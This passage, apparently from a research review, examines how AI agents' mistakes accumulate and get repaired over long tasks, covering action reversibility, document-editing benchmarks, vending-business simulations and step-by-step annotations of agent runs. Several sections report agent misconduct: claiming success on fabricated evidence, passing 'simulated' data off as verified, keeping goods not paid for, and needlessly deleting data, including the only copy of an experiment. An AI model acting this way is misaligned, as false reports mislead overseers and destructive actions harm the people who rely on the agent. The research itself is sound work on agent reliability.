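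The scheme depends on knowing D. Office work has no obvious equivalent of D, since a wrong exchange rate does not become easier to notice over time and may stay hidden until an audit. The general alternative is to do the work twice and compare the results, which assumes that two errors will never give the same wrong answer. That assumption is reasonable for random faults in computer memory but much less safe for two runs of the same AI model, which can misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

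### Which of an agent's actions can be undone

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply this theory to agents in *Revisable by Design*. They divide an agent's state into what it believes and what it has changed in the world. The beliefs are in its context, the text the model works from, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point. The state of the world is only partly reversible, so they sort actions into four classes by reversibility.

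| Class | Examples | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file, querying a database | Nothing, because the world has not changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file, setting a flag | An exact inverse, such as deleting the file |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | A correction, or a cancellation with a fee |
| Irreversible | A settled payment, deleting data without a backup | No remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one |

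("Idempotent" usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that change nothing at all.)

Their main claim is that reversibility limits how well an agent can change course. If a compensable action conflicts with what the user now wants, the agent has to do extra work to compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the user. A more capable model can avoid taking such actions, but once it has taken one, better planning won't remove these consequences. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it usefully corrects the idea that smarter agents will be able to fix anything.

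Another of their results is less convincing. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and conclude that if the ratio is 0.75, at least a quarter of the actions in a run will on average carry unavoidable costs. That would follow if agents used every tool equally often, but an agent with three tools for reading and one for email may read a hundred files before sending one message.

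Rolling back an agent's beliefs is also difficult. If the harness cuts the context back to Monday, the agent no longer knows about the email it sent on Wednesday. This is the inconsistency between a sender and a receiver that Elnozahy and colleagues describe. Zhai and colleagues' algorithm handles this by giving the agent the current state of the world when it replans. An agent that keeps notes in a file has also stored some of its beliefs in the world, and cutting the context doesn't remove them.

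The algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new request, returns to the point just before it, compensates where possible and continues from there. It was tested in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, where the user changed the request partway through in a way that conflicted with something the agent had already done. A judge model gave the results an average of 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, a difference that could easily be chance. The algorithm discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, while starting again discarded 11.4. Agents that knew the revised request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for learning of the change late.

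These runs leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is noticing a silent error and working out what to look for. The agent was given that information when the user announced the change.

An action can also change class over time. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes a category for actions that an agent can undo only while some condition holds. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday would fit it. *POLAR* also scores any side effect outside the system as irreversible, whereas Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. For the wrong profit figure, either classification could be right, because a correction works well if it arrives before the owner signs the lease but does little good afterwards.

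### When other work comes to depend on a mistake

A mistake can become permanent even if every action in the run is reversible. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) analyses how this happens in databases. Transactions that read the results of a mistaken one become dependent on it. Undoing the mistake properly would mean undoing them too, and then whatever depends on them, which is called cascading aborts. Databases usually prevent this by hiding a transaction's results until it is complete and treating completed transactions as permanent.

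But a transaction can complete and later turn out to be wrong. Korth and colleagues call such a transaction "committed erroneously", and the wrong exchange rate is an example. Their solution is to compensate for the mistaken transaction and leave the transactions that depend on it in place. For example, a shop refunds a customer who returns goods. By then it may also have ordered replacement stock and added the customer to a mailing list, and whether to reverse those steps is a matter of policy.

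Korth and colleagues judge compensation by comparing its result with what would have happened if the mistaken transaction had never run. Compensation can fail this test even when it runs without error. Suppose a booking program reserves the last seat on a flight by mistake and cancels the reservation a day later. In between, the airline turns away another customer, who buys a ticket elsewhere. The cancellation corrects the count of free seats, but without the mistake that customer would have been on the plane.

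Dependence can also make a repair take too long to be worth attempting. Suppose somebody uses each affected document to write one new document every week. One faulty document becomes 2 after a week, 16 after four weeks and 256 after eight. If each takes 20 minutes to find and correct, the repair grows from 20 minutes to about five hours and then to about 85 hours. Each document is still as easy to edit as before, but at some point the firm will decide to leave the errors in place.

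Finding the documents affected by an error may be harder than editing them. A database can log which transactions used a record, but offices rarely track who relied on a number in an email. People also adapt to errors without recognising them. A bookkeeper who sees that the euro accounts don't match the bank statements may add a correcting entry by hand. If somebody later fixes the exchange rate that caused the mismatch, that entry makes the accounts wrong again.

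The repair model above gave each open mistake the same chance of repair at every step. If more work comes to depend on a mistake over time, that chance probably falls as the mistake gets older, so the model overestimates the chance of repairing mistakes that people notice late. Requiring an agent to ask for approval before any irreversible action would not prevent mistakes from becoming permanent in this way, because the agent may never take such an action.

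## Experiments with long chains of delegated edits

When an agent edits the same document many times, each edit starts from the previous output, so an early mistake can spread into later work even though every single edit is easy to undo. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much of a document survives a chain of edits. They tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including Python programs, accounts, sheet music and weaving patterns.

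### Edits that should cancel out

Grading thousands of edits by hand would take many experts. Laban and colleagues avoided this by writing the edits in pairs, where the second instruction reverses the first. A perfect model would restore the original document by the end of each pair, or round trip, so a program can grade the result by comparing it with the original.

One of the benchmark's 310 work environments contains the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model must first split the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merge them back into one file in date order. It receives each instruction in a new session, with access only to the current files. If the model drops a payment while splitting the ledger, the merge can't restore it, because no file still contains it. The next pair of edits, which might convert the amounts to euros and back, then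 starts from the damaged ledger. This environment has ten such pairs, along with five distractor files that the edits don't need, such as the organisation's reimbursement policy.

Each of the other environments also starts from a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and has five to ten pairs of edits, plus 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors. In the main experiment, every model made ten round trips, or 20 edits, in each environment.

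Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. The recipe program gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. It takes nothing off for changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg, but a lot for changing it to 800 g. A few wrong quantities can lower the score as much as a missing paragraph, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

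A high score doesn't prove that the edits were right, either. If a model converted the ledger to euros at the wrong rate and converted it back at the same rate, it would score 100%, so this test could miss the wrong exchange rate in the bookkeeping example. A model can also make a round trip easier by doing only part of the first edit. GPT 5.4 classified about 17% of a sample of 12,409 edits as partial. The benchmark measures whether content survives editing, and its scores probably make the models look somewhat better than they are.

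### How much the models lost

All 19 models lost content, about 50% on average over the 20 edits. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25%. The table shows six of the models. Its third column is calculated from the second, assuming that a model loses the same share of the remaining content on every round trip.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | After 10, if losses multiplied | After 10, measured | Runs with a sudden drop |
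|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | under 0.1% | 14.7% | 96% |

Sudden drops, defined as losses of at least 10 points in one round trip, accounted for at least 80% of the total loss in every model tested. A typical damaged document therefore came through several round trips almost intact and then lost a large part of its score in a single trip. The better models had these drops later and less often.

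Short tests can be misleading about how models compare over long chains of edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were nearly 16 points apart after ten.

Results also varied widely by document type. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. In Python, 17 of the 19 models edited files almost without loss. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate test of single round trips, GPT 5.2 did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose, and had more trouble with edits that reorganise a whole document, like splitting the ledger, than with local changes. Programmers who judge agents by how they handle Python may expect too much of them in other domains.

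All of these models date from March 2026 or earlier. Scores rose quickly up to then, from 14.7% for the tested version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for the tested version of GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later. Today's models would presumably score higher still, but we can't infer how much higher from the 2026 figures.

### Does the damage compound?

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "compounding", which is right in the sense that damage accumulates. But the results don't support the claim that losses multiply, or that each error makes the next one more likely, which readers may also take the word to mean.

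Simple multiplication, like the pⁿ calculation, is too pessimistic here. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of its remaining score on the first round trip but only 0.8% on the tenth. It scored 71.5% after ten round trips, whereas losing 5.7% each time would have left about 56% (0.943¹⁰). In a longer experiment with 50 round trips, it finished with 58.7% instead of the predicted 5% or so, though it was still slowly losing content.

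Sudden drops follow the same pattern. About 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had one on the first round trip. If that rate had held, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but 55% did.

Part of the reason is repetition. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so a run of ten round trips repeats some of them. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on a smaller set of documents by having models repeat a single pair of edits ten times. GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the score, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. Most damage seems to happen the first time a model makes a new kind of edit. A bookkeeper whose agent produces the same report every month might therefore see less damage than one who keeps asking for something new. Laban and colleagues expect losses would be larger if every edit were different.

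Averaging across documents probably explains some of the slowdown too, as it may for METR's falling hazard rates. Suppose half of all documents are never damaged, while the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content on each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten it is about 65%, well above the 56% you get by raising 94.3% to the tenth power, although the fragile documents are still losing content at a constant rate. The average therefore overstates how much of a fragile document survives.

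Scores fall further over repeated round trips when documents are larger. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3% after one round trip and 91.4% after ten. With 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1% and then 59.9%, so the gap between the two sizes grew from 7 points to over 31. Laban and colleagues overstate this effect when they say that document size and length of interaction "compound multiplicatively". By their own estimate, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten, so ten times as many round trips made the penalty only about five times as large.

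Distractor files have a similar effect. Removing them improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after the first round trip, which could be chance, but by 6.3 points after the tenth. An office agent with access to a shared drive will often have far more than five irrelevant files in view, and a quick trial wouldn't reveal the harm they do.

### Recovering a damaged document

Sudden drops should be easier to recover from than slow decay. If the harness saved a checkpoint before each edit and checked the result afterwards, a rollback would lose only that edit. Such a check would have caught most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. Without one, the models recovered little of what they lost. In an average run, GPT 5.4's drops totaled 32.7 points, but it finished 28.5 points down, so it seems to have regained about 4. A later edit can fix a formatting fault from an earlier one, but it can't recreate a missing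 payment. But nobody asked the models to look for errors, so these results are weak evidence of how well they could repair them if they tried.

Laban and colleagues separated content that had disappeared from content that was still there but wrong. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with corruption making up the rest. A second analysis, based on labelled failures, found the same tendency but a smaller difference between models. Corruption is harder to notice than deletion, since a user may see that a ledger has become much shorter but miss wrong amounts in one of the right length.

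Applying those shares to the overall scores suggests that corruption accounted for roughly 24 of the about 85 points GPT 4o lost, and roughly 20 of the about 27 Opus 4.6 lost. The comparison is imperfect because the shares come from only 38 of the domains, and GPT 4o had deleted much of the material it might otherwise have corrupted. Still, most of the improvement between the two models seems to be in deletion, which people are more likely to spot than corruption.

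The experiment had no human reviewers, so we don't know whether users would have noticed the damage. The closest evidence comes from an AI judge, GPT 5.4, which Laban and colleagues gave the original and edited versions of thousands of documents and asked to rate how well the meaning had survived. Among documents that had kept roughly their original length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores. AI judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly. Some of the disagreement may reflect how the scoring programs weight different parts of a document. But users may miss damage that the judge could catch, because the judge saw both versions and a busy user may look only at the latest one.

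### Tools and Microsoft's caveats

Four GPT models all did worse when given tools than in the main experiment, where models had to write out the whole edited document. Laban and colleagues gave them a simple harness for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code, to test whether they would make fewer errors if they could change one line and leave the rest alone. Their final scores were about 6 points lower on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

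Tools may still be useful despite this result, because the models often didn't use them in the way that would have helped. GPT 4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and mostly wrote the files out directly. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% and had one of the smaller losses. The tasks also required some reading and judgement, so a short program could seldom do all the work. The experiment didn't test a harness that compares every new ledger with the old one, payment by payment.

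The paper attracted enough attention that Microsoft, where its authors work, published a clarification in May 2026. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure task success, user outcomes or a model's overall ability. It gives the loss for strong models as 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and under 1% for Python. It also says that the harness was simplified, and that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools.

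These are fair points, and the last is plausible, since a check on totals would catch many errors in a ledger. But Microsoft gives no measurements of how much such systems help.

### Models that see their own mistakes

In DELEGATE-52, errors pass from one session to the next through the document. They can also pass through the model's context. Sinha and colleagues isolated this route in their running-total experiment, in which models made more errors after a record full of wrong answers.

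They call the effect self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. Length alone can also cause errors, but making models bigger had largely solved that problem. Very large models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers in their context were correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

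Asking models to check their earlier work did not help much. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checking used up their context and their performance later collapsed. Qwen3 models trained to reason gained almost nothing, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking old sums. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better. This is possible here because the model needs only the latest total. An agent that could no longer see last week's instructions might make worse mistakes.

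The models trained to reason didn't need the fix, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in one go. The largest models couldn't reliably add more than about six without it, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it. By the time the paper appeared, the self-conditioning finding therefore no longer held for models trained to reason, though their accuracy still declined over many turns.

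It is less clear whether the effect persists in messier work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it has no better approach, so these figures are at best a rough guide.

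Even if self-conditioning were completely cured, errors could still accumulate in the document itself. Every edit in DELEGATE-52 began in a fresh session, with no earlier conversation to imitate, and the documents still deteriorated. Clearing an agent's context does not correct the mistakes it has already made in the document.

### Businesses that derail

In both of these experiments, models get no feedback when something goes wrong, whereas an agent running a business can see that shelves are empty or money is running out. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine to test how they respond to this kind of feedback.

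Its best-known failure is a Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that lasted only about 18 simulated days. The agent wrongly concluded that an order had arrived and told a second agent to put the goods in the machine, which failed because there were no goods. The first agent misdiagnosed the problem. It searched for an emergency contact, wrote to a support team that didn't exist, and announced that the business was closing "due to complete system failure". Later it sent a complaint about fees charged after the closure. When the agent gave up, it could still have easily recovered by waiting for the delivery and trying again.

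The current version, Vending-Bench 2, is harder in some ways. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. On the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, which created the test, GPT-6 Astra ranks first with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

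GPT-6 Astra's final balances make an early collapse in any of its five runs unlikely, though they don't show whether a business went wrong and recovered or never went wrong. If one run had ended with only the initial $500, the other four would have needed to average about $19,300 to produce the reported average, and the results would vary far more than the reported margin of $1,074 allows. Breakdowns like those seen in 2025 therefore seem to be rare in the best current models, and newer models have overturned that finding too.

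However, they still aren't good at running a shop. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models aren't always better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, but it also kept goods it hadn't paid for. This raised its balance, but a real supplier might sue or refuse to deliver again.

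*AutoVend* (2026) studies a network of vending machines where every restocking requires a paid visit, so an agent that sends the wrong goods to a machine can correct the mistake only by paying for another trip. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock.

Andon Labs has since moved from simulated to real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents thought up their own businesses and ran them without human help. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026) reported in December, in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, after spending $65 per business on advertising. Another model's business, which sold funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

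Most new businesses would lose money in their first three days, so these losses don't show that the agents made mistakes. Nor is 77 hours long enough to tell whether the agents would eventually have made a profit. But they couldn't get back the money spent on advertising, even if they learned from it. In the simulation, by contrast, Andon Labs can restart a failed business with another $500 at no cost.

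## Studies of agent runs read step by step

To find out how often agents repair their mistakes, researchers have to read what the agents did at each step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,518 runs and released 1,423 labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

### What counts as a mistake

Most of the runs, 1,851, came from Terminal-Bench, where agents do tasks such as system administration and data analysis by typing commands into a Linux terminal. Another 565 came from versions of SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, and 102 came from a benchmark of biological data analysis. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps and used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

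Annotators marked a step as wrong if the agent committed to a decision instead of just reading something, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on the step's location was substantial (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

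Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent solves the task despite making a mistake. This definition excludes runs where the agent repairs its first mistake but fails because of a second, and it includes runs where the agent destroys something but still passes the final test.

How a study defines an error greatly affects its results. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs and also counted errors that the agent soon corrected. They found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, whereas Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in only 23% of successful Terminal-Bench runs. Both teams took many of their runs from the same public collection, so most of the gap probably comes from what they counted. A study that counts many small slips will tend to find that agents recover often.

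### How often agents recover

Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in about 1,120 runs. The agent never solved the task in 69.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% an AI judge found that the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. These percentages exclude 588 failed runs (43% of all failures) in which annotators could not find a single decisive mistake.

The averages also hide a large difference between the two main kinds of work.

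| | Software (SWE-bench) | Terminal work (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a wrong step | 259 | 829 |
| Solved despite the mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a right one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Failed runs that ended on a right step | 70.7% | 87.6% |

The overall failure rate is close to the terminal rate because, among the sample's runs with a mistake, terminal runs outnumber the others three to one. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have been about 55%.

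Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. Software projects usually come with tests. A test may fail if the agent's repair is wrong, and a passing test confirms a correct repair. In 76% of cases, software agents overlooked the first mistake in their reasoning about the task, but the tests often exposed it. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback to show whether they had fixed it.

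This is plausible, and it fits the Fermat run, where Lean checked every proof. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the tasks also differ in kind and probably in difficulty, and a terminal prints error messages too. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between domains "directional" because the samples are smaller. A better experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without a test suite.

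Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed. Terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. (The software figure differs from the 72% in the table, presumably because the comparison covers slightly different runs.) Pooling the two domains would make noticing look harmful, because most of it happened in terminal work, where recovery was rare. Limiting the damage from a mistake requires somebody to notice it, but an agent that writes "that was wrong" may still not know how to fix it.

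How an agent responds to signs of error seems to matter more than whether they appear. Zhao and colleagues found a visible sign of error in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such a sign, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counts only responses made before the run becomes unrecoverable. In failed runs, that point often came within a step or two of the decisive error, so the agent had little time to respond.

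In 24% of failed runs, the agent noticed a problem but misdiagnosed its cause and kept trying the wrong fix. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after their runs had become unrecoverable. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for failed attempts. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, usually after it had already gone wrong. Such claims make it harder for a reviewer to notice the failure in time.

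### Recovery counted mistake by mistake

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) came closer to measuring the repair rate in the model above. It ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, one of which simulates customer service. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each wrong step and checked whether the agent later corrected it. A correction counted only if the record showed that the error or its effects were gone, even if the agent said it had fixed the error.

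About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had errors. In the customer-service benchmark, it corrected every error in only 3.4% of such runs.

In one example similar to the bookkeeping mistake, the agent had to set a budget of 20,000 yuan on a user's account. It correctly converted the amount to $2,857.14 but entered 20,000 as the limit. It later noticed that it had used the wrong currency and corrected the limit, which was easy because it only had to overwrite one number. If the user had already overspent, correcting the limit would not have brought the money back.

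The 18.7% figure is the share of mistakes the agent ever corrected, while the repair rate r is the chance of repair at each step. We can roughly convert one to the other. In the runs that Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) annotated from the same two benchmarks for *AgentProcessBench*, the agent took about 10 to 16 steps. A mistake halfway through such a run leaves about six steps to correct it, so a repair rate between 0.03 and 0.04 would fix about 19% of mistakes. That rate falls between the repair model's rows for 0.05 and 0.01, where most 1,000-step runs end with a permanent error. But the estimate is for a small model with no human reviewer, and it leaves out errors that the judge missed.

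Li and Cai also trained the model to recover. They returned it to a saved state after it had gone wrong, gave it a hint, let it continue, and trained it on the result with the hint removed. Like DAgger, this gives the learner practice in situations its own mistakes lead to. The overall score on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of wrong steps corrected was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, and roughly four in five mistakes still went uncorrected.

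### Short spells of wrong steps, lasting damage

In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3.0% of the steps that followed a right step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. An agent that has just taken a wrong step therefore has a 59.6% chance of taking a right one next, and the average streak of wrong steps lasts about 1.7 steps (1/0.596). In terminal work, the average streak lasts about 2.4 steps.

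Rahman and colleagues interpret this clustering as one error causing the next. That probably explains part of it, but differences between runs can produce the same pattern. Suppose nine runs in ten contain no errors, and in the tenth every step has an independent 40% chance of being wrong. Wrong steps would then follow wrong ones 40% of the time and right ones only 2.5% of the time, although no error caused another. Errors were spread across more of the real runs, with 46% of the software runs containing a wrong step, but some of the clustering may still come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

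Annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at that point, so these short spells of wrong steps don't show that agents repaired their mistakes quickly. In the bookkeeping example, entering 1.08 instead of 1.18 is a wrong step, but converting the next invoice at the rate in the ledger could well count as a right one, because the agent has no new reason to doubt that rate. The spell would then end after one step, while the ledger stayed wrong all week. If agents did repair their mistakes in 1.7 steps on average, the repair rate would be about 0.6, three times the most optimistic value in the repair model. Terminal agents also returned to right steps quickly, yet they failed in 81% of the runs where they had made a mistake.

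Once an agent makes an error, Fan and colleagues instead mark every later step that depends on it as wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In failed runs, they marked between 32% and 65% of steps as wrong, depending on the benchmark. By Rahman and colleagues' local standard, roughly 10% of steps are wrong in software runs with a mistake, and roughly 20% in terminal runs. The tasks and models also differ, so the labelling rule explains only part of the gap. Fan and colleagues' rule is better for measuring how long a mistake keeps affecting later steps.

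Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct according to the local labels. This figure somewhat overstates how often a correct last step follows an earlier mistake, because it includes runs in which annotators found no wrong step at all. Those runs make up over 40% of the failures, and their last step is correct by definition. Among the failed runs that did contain a wrong step, roughly 70% ended on a correct one, so checking only an agent's last action would usually not reveal the problem.

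### How early mistakes begin

In the failed runs Zhao and colleagues studied, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and its first visible sign around step 16. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose changes the program Git tracks. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository there.

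Zhao and colleagues also marked the step at which each run became unrecoverable, and found that the median run reached it one step after the decisive error. They use "unrecoverable" to mean only that the agent never recovered. They put that point at step 6 in the website run, although the agent could presumably have moved the finished files into the repository at step 23. Their measure shows how soon agents stop questioning a mistake, but somebody may still be able to undo it for much longer.

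Wang and colleagues also found that mistakes began early in their 95 failed runs, most of which came from teams of AI agents answering research questions. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 41, no agent mentioned the evidence.

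Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state from a checkpoint just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of these runs, a minority. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have made the same mistake again. Rollback works well after a crash because the crash probably won't happen again, but after a bad decision the agent also needs to learn why the decision was bad.

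Wang and colleagues' results have several limits:

- They sampled only failed runs, which leaves out successful recoveries, about 430 of them in Zhao and colleagues' data. Agents may act on contradicting evidence more often in those runs.
- An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, with no systematic human check. Its choice of first mistake matched the step that human annotators had called decisive in 45% of 88 runs, and was within one step in 59%. The two labels have slightly different definitions, so some disagreement is to be expected.
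- Most of the runs were short. Of the 95, 59 came from a system whose median run had nine steps, so a mistake 18% of the way through such a run is at the second step. We can't assume that mistakes in a run of 1,000 steps would also begin in the first fifth.

Wang and colleagues also found failures that no agent had caused. In 26 of 58 runs from one part of their source data, the model provider's content filter had blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original human annotators had blamed a different agent for 21 of those 25 failures.

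### The few actions that change something

In another run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent.

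In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such actions matter more than others. They studied runs in which an agent served simulated airline or shop customers. State-changing actions, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, made up 14% to 18% of steps. That is about twenty times the share of agents' actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's usage figures, so most state-changing actions can probably be undone.

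For each run, the study measured how far the agent's number of state-changing actions differed from that of a correct reference solution, and did the same for actions that only gather information. It then estimated how each difference affected the odds of success. With GPT-5 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action multiplied the odds by 0.13. One such action would reduce an 80% chance of success, or odds of four to one, to about 34%. Each extra or missing information-gathering action multiplied the odds by 0.96, which would reduce the same 80% chance to about 79%. Across three models and both kinds of task, the multiplier ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for state-changing actions and from 0.81 to 0.99 for information-gathering ones.

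This result is less surprising given that the benchmark grades a run largely by whether the final database matches the expected one. An extra cancellation therefore almost guarantees failure, while an extra lookup leaves the database unchanged. The method counts actions without checking their content, so it would miss a refund of the wrong amount. It also doesn't separate actions the agent could have undone from those it couldn't.

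Still, the finding suggests putting checks before actions that change state. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each such action. It also trims old material from the context. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the safeguard raised the success rate of Qwen3-Thinking, an open model, from 58.5% to 78.2%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.1% to 80.3%. On the corrected shop tasks, Claude's score fell from 82.3% to 81.0%. An AI model played the customer, with instructions about what the customer wanted. Human reviewers may be less reliable, since they can tire of repeated requests to confirm.

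In a separate audit of all their runs, Rahman and colleagues used an AI judge to look for more serious actions. It found 65 unsafe ones, mostly overwriting files, deleting data or destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, and the agent acknowledged a risk in only 3% of cases. About 75% were irreversible, a rate of roughly one irreversible action in every 1,500 steps.

Some of these runs still counted as solved, so a pass rate would include them as successes. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, or at most about 1% of solved runs.

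A keyword scan for dangerous-looking commands would have missed 77% of these 65 actions. More than half were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct. The labels concern progress on the task, and deleting somebody's experiment can help a project by making room for it, so these labels aren't necessarily errors.

### AI judges as finders of mistakes

People can't read every step of every run, so one alternative is to have another AI model look for mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first wrong step in complete runs from TRAVERSE. In failed software runs, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the exact step 26.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 found it only 7.2% of the time. In terminal work, the best was GPT-5.5, with 32.3%. The judges often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs of each kind. All six models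 are older than today's best, which may do better.

Judges did better on the biology runs, where the best judge found the exact step 63.2% of the time, but those runs averaged only about ten steps. In Fan and colleagues' short runs, the best judge was right 65.8% of the time. That figure includes runs without errors, where the judge only had to say there were none.

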